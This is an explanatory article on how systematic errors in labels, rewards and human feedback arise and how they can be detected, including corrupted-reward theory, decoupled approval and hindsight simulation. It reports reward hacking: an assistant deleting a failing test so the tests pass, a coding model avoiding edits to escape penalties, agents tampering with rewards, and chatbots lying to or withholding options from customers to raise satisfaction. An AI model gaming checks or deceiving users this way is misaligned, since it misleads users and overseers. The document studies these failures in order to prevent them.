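# Systematic errors in labels, rewards and human feedback, and why single examples do not reveal them

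## What labels, rewards and human feedback are, and how systematic error differs from noise

Machine learning systems learn from signals that stand in for what people want, such as a label on a training example, a numerical reward for an action, or a person's judgement about which of two answers is better. All of these signals contain errors. Some errors are noise, which is scattered and largely cancels out with enough data. Others are systematic, meaning they recur whenever a certain kind of case comes up, and more data of the same kind only repeats them. A system trained on such data learns the systematic errors too, although each record may look correct on its own.

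### Labels and rewards

In supervised learning, developers give a model examples with answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match them. A label may be a category, such as "spam", or a judgment of which of two outputs is better. The algorithm has no other access to the truth, so a model that reproduces a wrong label scores as correct.

Reinforcement learning does without ready answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard setting as a loop. The system observes a state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the action. For a coding assistant, the state might be the project's files and the conversation so far, and the action might be an edit or a command. The rule by which the system chooses its actions is its policy,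 usually a neural network. The ordered record of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 for each of two edits and then −3 when the program crashes. The return is −1 without discounting, −0.53 with γ = 0.9, and +0.75 with γ = 0.5, so the choice of discount factor alone can give a failed episode a positive return.

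The observed reward is the number the system receives for a step, and the true reward is the step's actual value to the people concerned, which no log contains. The two can diverge when developers create a shaped reward by adding terms for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Shaping often makes the signal more vulnerable, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, because it can reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself.

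### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a model of human judgement in its place. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the usual procedure for language models into three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good responses that people have written.
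2. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, to those comparisons.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

The penalty is there because the policy may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, causing errors to grow during training.

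Raters report choices, and the reward model needs numbers. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers x to y is the logistic function of their difference:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal rewards give a 50% probability of choosing x. A difference of 1 in x's favor gives 73%, and a difference of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, gives 80%. To fit the rewards, developers start from the observed choices and look for the rewards that make those choices most probable. If 80% of raters choose x, the fitted difference is about 1.39. The formula therefore works well despite some disagreement, since occasional mistakes change the size of the difference but not the ranking.

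A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities the same, so comparisons can establish that one response is better than another but not that either is good.

When raters compare whole trajectories, the same formula applies with returns in place of rewards. Many methods for language models instead simplify the problem by treating the prompt as the state and the complete response as one action. Each episode then has a single step, so its trajectory contains no more information than the single data point. The trajectory of an assistant that works through dozens of edits and commands contains much more.

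### Noise and systematic error

The distinction between systematic and random error comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, an international committee that maintains the vocabulary of that science, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. In training data, noise is error that is independent from one data point to the next, so it averages out. Systematic error depends on the case in a regular way, so more data of the same kind does not remove it.

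Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 10 with a random error of 2 points (one standard deviation), and all of them tend to score long answers half a point too high. The average of 25 scores for a long answer has a random error of 2/√25 = 0.4 points. With 400 scores the random error shrinks to 0.1 points, but the half-point error from length stays the same.

A known systematic error does little harm because one can subtract it, but finding such an error requires a reference value from outside the data. For labels and rewards, this value comes from an expert check, which is an expensive evaluation of one case by someone with full information, whose verdict counts as correct.

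Votes show the same effect more drastically. Let 25 raters compare two responses, and let each of them err independently with probability 20%. The majority is wrong only if at least 13 raters err, and the probability of that is

Σ C(25, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25, ≈ 0.00037,

or about one prompt in 2,700. A group of mediocre raters produces nearly perfect labels.

Now suppose that 5% of prompts have a feature that misleads 80% of raters. For example, one response might be confident and well formatted but wrong. Each rater errs with probability 80% on these prompts, so the majority of 25 is wrong with probability 99.96%.

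| Raters | Majority wrong, ordinary prompts | Majority wrong, misleading prompts | Wrong labels overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 10.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 6.8% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 99.96% | 5.0% |

Going from one rater to 25 cuts the share of wrong labels from 23% to 5%, and adding more raters reduces it almost no further. About one in six wrong labels comes from a misleading prompt when there is one rater, compared with more than 99 in 100 when there are 25. The vote count can't be used to identify the misleading prompts, because 20 to 5 is the typical result on both kinds of prompt. A reward model therefore fits a gap of about 1.39 on both, but the gap has the wrong sign on the misleading prompts.

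The good result on ordinary prompts is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that voters are independent and that each is right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions rarely hold together. Voters who see the same evidence are not independent, because misleading evidence misleads many of them at once. Considering a single problem with its evidence fixed restores independence, but then most voters are wrong on some problems. Their example is an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. They give a weaker theorem for voters who do well on most problems and badly on some. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below certainty, at 95% with the numbers above.

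Annotators can agree with each other because they make the same mistake, so agreement alone doesn't show that their labels are accurate. In *SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether 100 pieces of model-written code would run. They were highly consistent with each other, but their agreement with an automatic check in a virtual environment was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.05 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement). Both had relied on surface cues and overestimated how much of the code would work.

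AI annotators can do worse than chance. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), they compared correct solutions to hard programming problems with incorrect ones by GPT-4, and preferred the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time. Slight differences in style may have been the cause. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, was able to run the code, its rate rose from 31% to 71%. A larger panel of similar annotators that could not run code would most likely have made the labels worse.

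*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this loss in a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each judged how one sentence relates to another in 1,000 pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), which was 2.2 for the nine judges. Even a low correlation can greatly reduce this number. For the 25 raters in the example above, the correlation is only about 0.1, but their votes are equivalent to about seven and a half independent ones. Kohli took the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each pair, so any mistake that most people share was counted as correct.

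### A coding assistant and its three signals

Consider a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands at a user's request, and whose developers train it on three signals. Each can mislead while every record looks fine:

- **User reactions.** A user accepts a change that looks right, and the bug in it surfaces weeks later, so the log contains a genuine acceptance of a bad edit.
- **Rewards for edits.** Every edit receives the score it deserves, while the difficult edits that the assistant avoided making receive no score at all.
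- **Paid comparisons.** A rater who cannot run the code honestly prefers the more confident of two answers, and the label faithfully records a mistaken belief.

Commercial assistants already learn from signals like these. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns its users' reactions into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. A clarifying question is often the right response, so a single conversation like this gives little reason to suspect a problem. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward before the rate of editing collapsed.

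*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) observes that a correct edit, suggested while a programmer types, can still be unwanted, so grading only correctness misses part of what users care about. Users' reactions were also distorted, because dismissals depended on how suggestions were displayed as well as on the code. When the Copilot team kept the model fixed but stopped showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%.

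The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in comparison data. It also lists drift, a change in an annotator's labels over time, which can't be seen in a single label.

### Three kinds of sequence

The word "sequence" can refer to three different records here, and they bear on different errors.

A trajectory records the assistant's steps in one episode, so it can show that the tests passed at step nine because the assistant had deleted the failing test at step four.

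A rater history is the ordered record of one rater's answers. It might contain opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses, one given in the morning and the other in the evening. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that testing consistency over time requires repeated items across sessions, so even a long history cannot be used to check for this if it has no repeats.

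A training history records how a model's predictions on each example changed from one pass through the training data to the next. A model may predict for many passes that response B is better and switch to the labelled answer, A, only at the end. This late switch is a reason to recheck the label, though the example may instead be hard.

Anyone deciding whether to trust a signal should first ask whether the data could reveal the error at all, because some errors provably cannot be detected with any amount of data. The next questions are whether the system receives rewards before anyone knows the outcome, and whether shaping or discarded records have changed what the rewards measure. Then it helps to ask what the people giving feedback could see, whether they agree with themselves and with each other, and whether they gain by misreporting. Wrong labels that these checks miss may still stand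 out in the training history, and comparing whole episodes may reveal errors that ratings of single steps miss. Expert checks are the most expensive, so their number and timing are best decided last, when the other results show where they are needed.

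## Testing whether the data could show the error at all

Data can reveal an error only if they would look different without it. One can check this by describing two possible worlds, one where the signal is right and one where it is wrong, and working out how probable each data set would be in both. If the probabilities are always equal, no analysis can tell the two worlds apart, however much data there is. If they differ, the size of the difference determines how much data a test needs.

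Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give the formal version. A model with parameters θ is identifiable if two settings of the parameters can produce the same distribution of data only when they are the same setting:

p(X; θ) = p(X; θ′) implies θ = θ′

Suppose reviewers approve 74% of a coding assistant's edits. At least three worlds fit that number:

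| World | Good edits | Reviewers' error rate | One reviewer approves | Three out of three approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 80% | 10% | 74% | 58.3% |
| Careless reviewers | 90% | 20% | 74% | 46.2% |
| Misled reviewers | 20% | 90% | 74% | 58.3% |

With careful reviewers, for example, the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If each edit gets only one review, even a million reviews cannot show whether the reviewers are careful or careless, but three independent reviews per edit can. For labels that are independent given the true class, Nguyen and colleagues show that 2C − 1 labels per item are necessary and sufficient, where C is the number of classes. That is three labels per item for two classes and 1,999 for 1,000 classes.

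Even then, the result does not settle which class is the good edits and which is the bad. The misled reviewers call good edits bad and bad edits good, so they produce the same figures as the careful ones, however many reviews there are. Statisticians usually rule out the swapped answer by assuming that reviewers are right more often than wrong, but this assumption fails whenever a case misleads most of them.

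Because collecting 1,999 labels per item is too expensive, Nguyen and colleagues generate extra labels from those of similar items, assuming that people label similar items similarly. The method did well on several benchmarks. It offers less protection against systematic errors, because these are likely to recur on similar items, and the borrowed labels would then repeat them.

### The corrupt reward model

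Rewards allow the same kind of swap. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s that turns the true reward into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s leaves the reward unchanged where the signal is accurate. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C_s turns every true reward there into 1. The error is systematic because the robot gets the same wrong number each time it returns.

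The agent receives the history of states, actions and observed rewards, but never the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, which is the true reward the best policy for the actual world would collect minus the true reward the agent collects. Since the agent is not told which world it is in, they consider its worst-case regret over a class of possible worlds.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

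If the class contains every possible true reward and every possible corruption, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the maximum. The proof inverts the true reward and the corruption together:

1. Take any world, with true reward Ṙ and corruption functions C_s.
2. Build a second world with the opposite true rewards, Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s), and with corruption functions that first undo this change, C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).
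3. The observed reward in the second world is C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), the same as in the first. Actions also have the same effects in both, so under any policy every possible history has the same probability in both worlds.
4. A policy therefore behaves the same way in both. If it collects an expected true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the second.
5. Let M and m be the highest and lowest true reward that any policy can collect in the first world. The regret there is M − G. In the second world the best policy collects t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
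6. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Since M − m is the largest regret possible in the first world, starting from the world where it is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the best policy collects 90 over 100 steps and the worst collects 10. A policy that collects 70 has a regret of 20 in the first world and 60 in the second. A policy that collects 50 has a regret of 40 in both, which is the lowest regret any policy can guarantee.

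A coding assistant's rewards show how strange the inverted world can be:

| Outcome | Observed reward | True reward, ordinary world | True reward, inverted world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deletes the failing test | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the bug in place | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The logged rewards fit the ordinary world and the inverted world equally well. In the ordinary world, only the reward for deleting the test is wrong, while in the inverted world that reward is right and the other two are wrong. Anyone would dismiss the inverted world because of what they already know about software.

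Everitt and colleagues consider their theorem unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Its practical use is to make developers state their assumptions about that connection.

### What whole trajectories add

The third step of the proof applies to complete histories of any length, so recording whole trajectories instead of single rewards helps only when combined with an assumption that relates data points to one another. In the earlier example of the deleted test, the log shows a deletion followed by a success, which is suspicious only if we assume that deleting a test does not repair the code.

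User behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really works with probability μ then seems to work with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

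If 40% of an assistant's edits are good, a user who recognizes every good edit but overlooks half of the bad ones will judge 70% of the edits to be good. This user will make the same choices as a careful user whose assistant is right 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users produce sequences of choices with identical distributions, for sequences of any length, if both start with the same beliefs and follow the same learning rule. In their simulations, classifiers used to identify the biased user from up to 800 choices were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

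Deliberate interventions can sometimes distinguish biased from unbiased users when passive data cannot. Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which users discount failures more heavily the better they think of an option. When an option suddenly fails every time, an unbiased user soon abandons it, while a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds of forced failures were enough to distinguish the two almost completely. Biechy and colleagues consider that many failures far too disruptive for real products, and they would prohibit fabricated results. The intervention also fails to detect some biases, because a user who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user would. As with passive data, we therefore need to check whether an intervention's results would differ with and without the bias.

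A preference for simple explanations may not be enough to rule out inverted worlds. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine this problem for human behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into actions. Someone who competently pursues a goal acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets every decision backwards. Describing the second person takes little more than two extra minus signs, so the first description is hardly simpler. A description in which the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule may even be simpler than the first. The argument is only semi-formal, because it measures simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring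 what people want requires assumptions about their goals or their mistakes that observation alone cannot supply.

With such an assumption, trajectories become much more informative. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers the reward function from an expert's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers the case where the discount factor and the effects of actions are known, and the expert's choices follow a known formula that makes better actions more probable. Behaviour then determines the reward function except for terms that come from a number attached to each state, and these terms do not change which policy is best in that environment. But if the formula leaves out a blind spot of the expert's, the algorithm will treat the resulting mistakes as preferences.

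### When the agent can only observe a reward on the spot

Assuming that only a few states are corrupt is natural, but it is not enough for an agent that learns only from its own rewards. The assumption does exclude most inverted worlds, since inverting an accurate signal makes nearly every state corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues show this under generous conditions. The agent can reach every state and stay there, many states have high true rewards, and only a few can be corrupt. They consider an agent that maximizes observed reward and a more cautious one that treats observed reward as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects. For some classes of worlds, both agents have a long-run regret per step of

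1 − 1/n

where n is the number of states that the designers have not made safe from corruption. The largest conceivable regret per step is 1. With 10 such states the regret is 0.9, and with 100 it is 0.99.

The cautious agent fails because it eventually settles on one state. There is another world with the same observed rewards where that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, but the agent spends the rest of its time in one of the worst states.

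The agent cannot detect the error because it learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the shower inflates the robot's reward, nothing the robot observes elsewhere can contradict the inflated reward, because the robot observes the shower's reward only from inside the shower.

An agent without better feedback can still reduce the damage by optimizing less. A quantilising agent picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of always choosing the state with the highest observed reward. Under the same generous conditions, if a share c of the states is corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the agent's long-run regret per step at or below 1 − (1 − √c)². For c = 0.1%, this bound is about 0.06.

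In a simulated grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents averaged almost the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77. With one good tile instead of four, their true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, so the method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones.

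### Decoupled feedback

Decoupled feedback lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues write R̂_s(s′) for the reward of state s′ as observed from state s. They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes a reward. A corrupt state can therefore distort every reward observed from it, while observations of the same rewards from an uncorrupted state stay accurate.

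Their smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of s₁ first and that of s₂ second, and a dash marks a reward that the agent cannot observe:

| Feedback | Observed from s₁ | Observed from s₂ | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
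| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the feedback from both states indicates the same rewards. These must be the true rewards, because any others would require both states to be corrupt, which the assumption excludes. With ordinary feedback, the agent can exclude only (1, 0), because both observations would then be wrong. The true rewards could still be (0, 0) if s₂ is corrupt, or (1, 1) if s₁ is.

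Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one from either a state known to be safe or more than 2q states. One safe state is enough because observations from it are always correct. With more than 2q states, at most q observations are wrong and at least q + 1 are right, so the majority is correct.

For q = 1 this means three observers. Two were enough in the example because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one of them was corrupt but not which one.

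The agent must also be able to reach every state. The cautious agent's average regret then falls to zero in the long run, compared with 0.9 or more in the earlier case.

An expert check is a safe observer by definition. For a coding assistant, a safe observer could be a separate machine that the assistant cannot modify and that runs the original tests on the finished code. Deleting a test in the working copy would then not change the result.

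*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea within a single state. At each step the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, a supervisor rates the other, and training uses only the rating. Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 5 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the tampering action is rated 5 and the honest action 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent has just tampered, the honest action is rated 6 and the tampering action 5. If it has not, they are rated 1 and 0. The honest action is rated 1 higher either way, so training favours it.

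Decoupled approval works because the tampering raises all ratings equally. If it raised only the ratings of tampering actions, or replaced every rating with a constant, honest actions could lose their advantage. The supervisor must also judge the long-term effects of an action correctly. In a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed well at their task.

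### When all observers share a bias

Decoupled feedback can correct for corrupt observers only if they are a minority. If every rater prefers confident answers, then every observer is corrupt on prompts where the confident answer is worse. The number of corrupt observers, q, then equals the total, so the requirement of more than 2q observers cannot be met. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a world in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way can look exactly like one without corruption. Evaluators who see only part of an episode can create a similar ambiguity.

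A majority vote among nine observers is right only if at most four of them are wrong, and AI judges often break this assumption. In the nine-model panel that Kohli tested, the majority was wrong on 28% of sentence pairs, so at least five judges were wrong on each of those pairs. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been wrong on only about 6%. Across four data sets, established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and that of independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers to set the weights.

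Choosing judges from different companies does not stop them from making similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each consisted of judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each model family lowered the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all judges received the same prompt. In juries of a single Qwen3 model, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97. By Kohli's formula, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes.

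To expose a shared bias, developers need a check whose errors have a different cause. When the output is code, one option is to run it, because a confident tone doesn't affect whether a program crashes.

### Knowing where feedback is biased

Suppose developers have a complete list of the prompts on which a bias affects the raters, and these make up 5% of all prompts. Even so, collecting more labels on those prompts may achieve nothing.

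Each listed prompt has a confident response and a cautious one, and the same style is better on all of them. The probability that a label favours the confident response depends on which style is better and on how the raters err:

| Better response | Raters on these prompts | Probability that a label favours the confident response |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Right 80% of the time | 80% |
| Cautious | Wrong 80% of the time | 80% |
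| Confident | Wrong 80% of the time | 20% |
| Cautious | Right 80% of the time | 20% |

If the developers also know that raters usually choose the worse response on these prompts, the possible probabilities are 80% if the cautious response is better and 20% if the confident one is. Labels can then settle the question. Let ε be the distance of these probabilities from 50%, here 0.3. After T labels, the chance that the majority points to the wrong world is at most

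exp(−2ε²T)

This is below 1% with 26 labels. Without the list, the developers would need about 520 labels on randomly chosen prompts, because only one in 20 prompts is affected.

There is also a limit that no method can beat. The Kullback-Leibler divergence κ measures how well one label distinguishes two worlds, and for a label on an affected prompt it is

κ = 2ε · ln((1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)) ≈ 0.83

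If a share α of prompts is affected and both worlds are equally likely at the start, the chance of error after n labels on random prompts is at least

¼ · exp(−nακ)

With α = 0.05, getting this below 1% takes at least 78 labels. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/α and, for a weak bias, to 1/ε². Rare and subtle errors therefore take many labels to detect, though not exponentially many. Knowing where the errors are reduces the number needed by a factor of 1/α, which is 20 here.

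All of this depends on knowing the direction of the bias, that is, whether raters lean towards the better response or away from it. If the list shows only where raters are unreliable, the confident response may be better and the raters mostly right, or the cautious response may be better and the raters mostly wrong. In both cases, a label favours the confident response with probability 80%. The divergence between the two label distributions is therefore zero, and no number of additional labels would change the odds.

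If the raters lean the same way on every listed prompt, either toward the better response or away from it, developers can almost certainly learn which by comparing one expert verdict with the votes of 25 raters on the same prompt. This is useful even when the confident response is better on some prompts and the cautious one on others. If the raters lean away from the better response, developers can reverse the majority vote of 25 independent raters on each listed prompt and will almost always be right.

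Reversing the labels does not help if raters choose the confident response 80% of the time regardless of which response is better. Their labels then contain no information about quality, so the developers need expert checks or another independent source of that information for those prompts.

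## Checking rewards that are given before the outcome is known

A user can accept a coding assistant's edit within seconds, but a bug in it may take weeks to surface. The developers can wait for the outcome before they reward the edit, or they can base the reward on a forecast of the outcome. Either choice can introduce systematic errors.

### Waiting or forecasting

A model can be updated many times before an outcome is known. Cursor, for example, can release a new version every five hours. At that pace, a team that waited three weeks for each outcome would be learning from the behaviour of a model about 100 versions old.

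Labeling edits too early produces systematic errors. Suppose 10% of edits contain a bug, and half of these bugs surface within two weeks. A team that labels edits after two weeks will record 5% as faulty and mislabel the other 5% as good. Advertisers have the same problem with customers who click today and buy next week. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising, lists several corrections, including modeling the elapsed time. In the bug example, 5 of every 95 edits that look clean after two weeks still contain a bug, so the team can treat each as 5.3% likely to be faulty. To do this, it must know from older edits how quickly bugs surface.

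A late outcome can also be hard to learn from, because it depends on many decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) addresses this in a simulated business, where waiting takes only computing time. The simulation returns to a saved morning and runs four continuations with the same history and the same future random events, so that differences in the result come from the agent's decisions. Comparing the continuations still fails when success is rare. One agent did better than a reference run only 4.2% of the time. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, all four fail in 84% of groups, and a reward for success is then the same for every attempt. A newer model and better instructions raised the success rate to 37.5%, at which all four would fail in only 15% of groups.

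Outside simulations, developers often base rewards on a forecast instead of the actual outcome. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender whose real goal is to get users to come back within a certain time. Its developers replace that goal with a learned prediction of what a user will do after opening a recommended item. In RLHF, the forecast usually comes from a person, who rates an answer before acting on it.

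Rewarding a system based on a forecast is safe if the system can raise the forecast only by improving the outcome. An assistant can also raise it by influencing the person who makes the forecast, because it talks to that person.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this problem a formal description. A user talks to an assistant and then acts on what it said. The user's utility is the return from that point on, with rewards that reflect the user's own preferences. Let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. Two different values follow, depending on where s comes from:

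- **Foresight value** is the average of EU(s, z) when s follows the user's beliefs after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value** is the average of EU(s, z) when s follows a world model, which is a model that predicts outcomes and here has not seen the conversation.

The state of mind z appears in both because advice is supposed to affect what people do, but not whether a television has the features on its label.

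Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it does not, and buying nothing is worth 0. The product data do not specify the resolution, and 20% of televisions with this information missing have 8K.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution is not specified | 20% | Does not buy | 0 | 0 |
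| It has 8K | 95% | Buys | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The false answer raises the foresight value from 0 to 0.9 because it changes the customer's beliefs. It lowers the hindsight value to −0.6 because it affects that value only through the purchase. A chatbot therefore has an incentive to lie if it is trained on immediate ratings, but not if it is trained on the hindsight value.

This resembles decoupled feedback because the agent's action cannot affect the source of the reward information. Liang and colleagues stress that the world model does not need to be accurate, since its errors do not depend on what the assistant tells the user. But a policy can still exploit errors already in the world model, and large ones can restore the incentive to give a false answer. If the world model assigned 8K a 60% probability, the purchase would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and the false answer would again score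 higher than the honest one.

### Training on simulated outcomes

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer makes a decision after each conversation, and a language model supplies the outcome. An evaluator gives feedback only after that.

Liang and colleagues tested it on chatbots that advise people about products in an online marketplace, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot sees three options, each with a price and eight features, some of which are unspecified. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which options meet it. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

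The true utility of a decision is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If a customer pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438, the utility is 0.77.

As training on immediate feedback progressed, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table shows the final results in the marketplace for the small model Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO uses a reward model, as in the usual RLHF procedure, while DPO adjusts the policy directly to fit the comparisons.

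| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. Yet the customers were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. Satisfaction and utility diverged in the same way for restaurants and courses.

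Simulation quality mattered less than one might expect. PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12 when the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, compared with 0.18 when the model ten times its size simulated them.

### Immediate ratings in the human study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

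| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings alone would have shown no clear difference between the two chatbots, because the gap of 0.05 points is about a third of its standard error. If the gap were real, detecting it with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 6,200 users per chatbot, and the worse chatbot would have the higher ratings. About 25 users per chatbot would be enough to detect the difference in ratings given after the outcome.

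Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, but they found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback. A rating can therefore be a good forecast for one model and a poor one for another, so developers who validate ratings before training on them can't assume the ratings will stay valid afterwards.

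### Limits of hindsight simulation

The outcomes in these experiments were simple. Each customer made one purchase with one clear requirement. Participants in the human study were not spending their own money and learned the outcome within minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. They also found that their simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority of 30 participants in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios, a true agreement rate of 75% would still be plausible.

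Feedback given after the outcome can also be incomplete. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. That purchase has a true utility of 0.81, but an evaluator who learns only about the purchased product has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight and note that it may still reward concealing information. Showing the evaluator the facts about all the options would reveal the omission.

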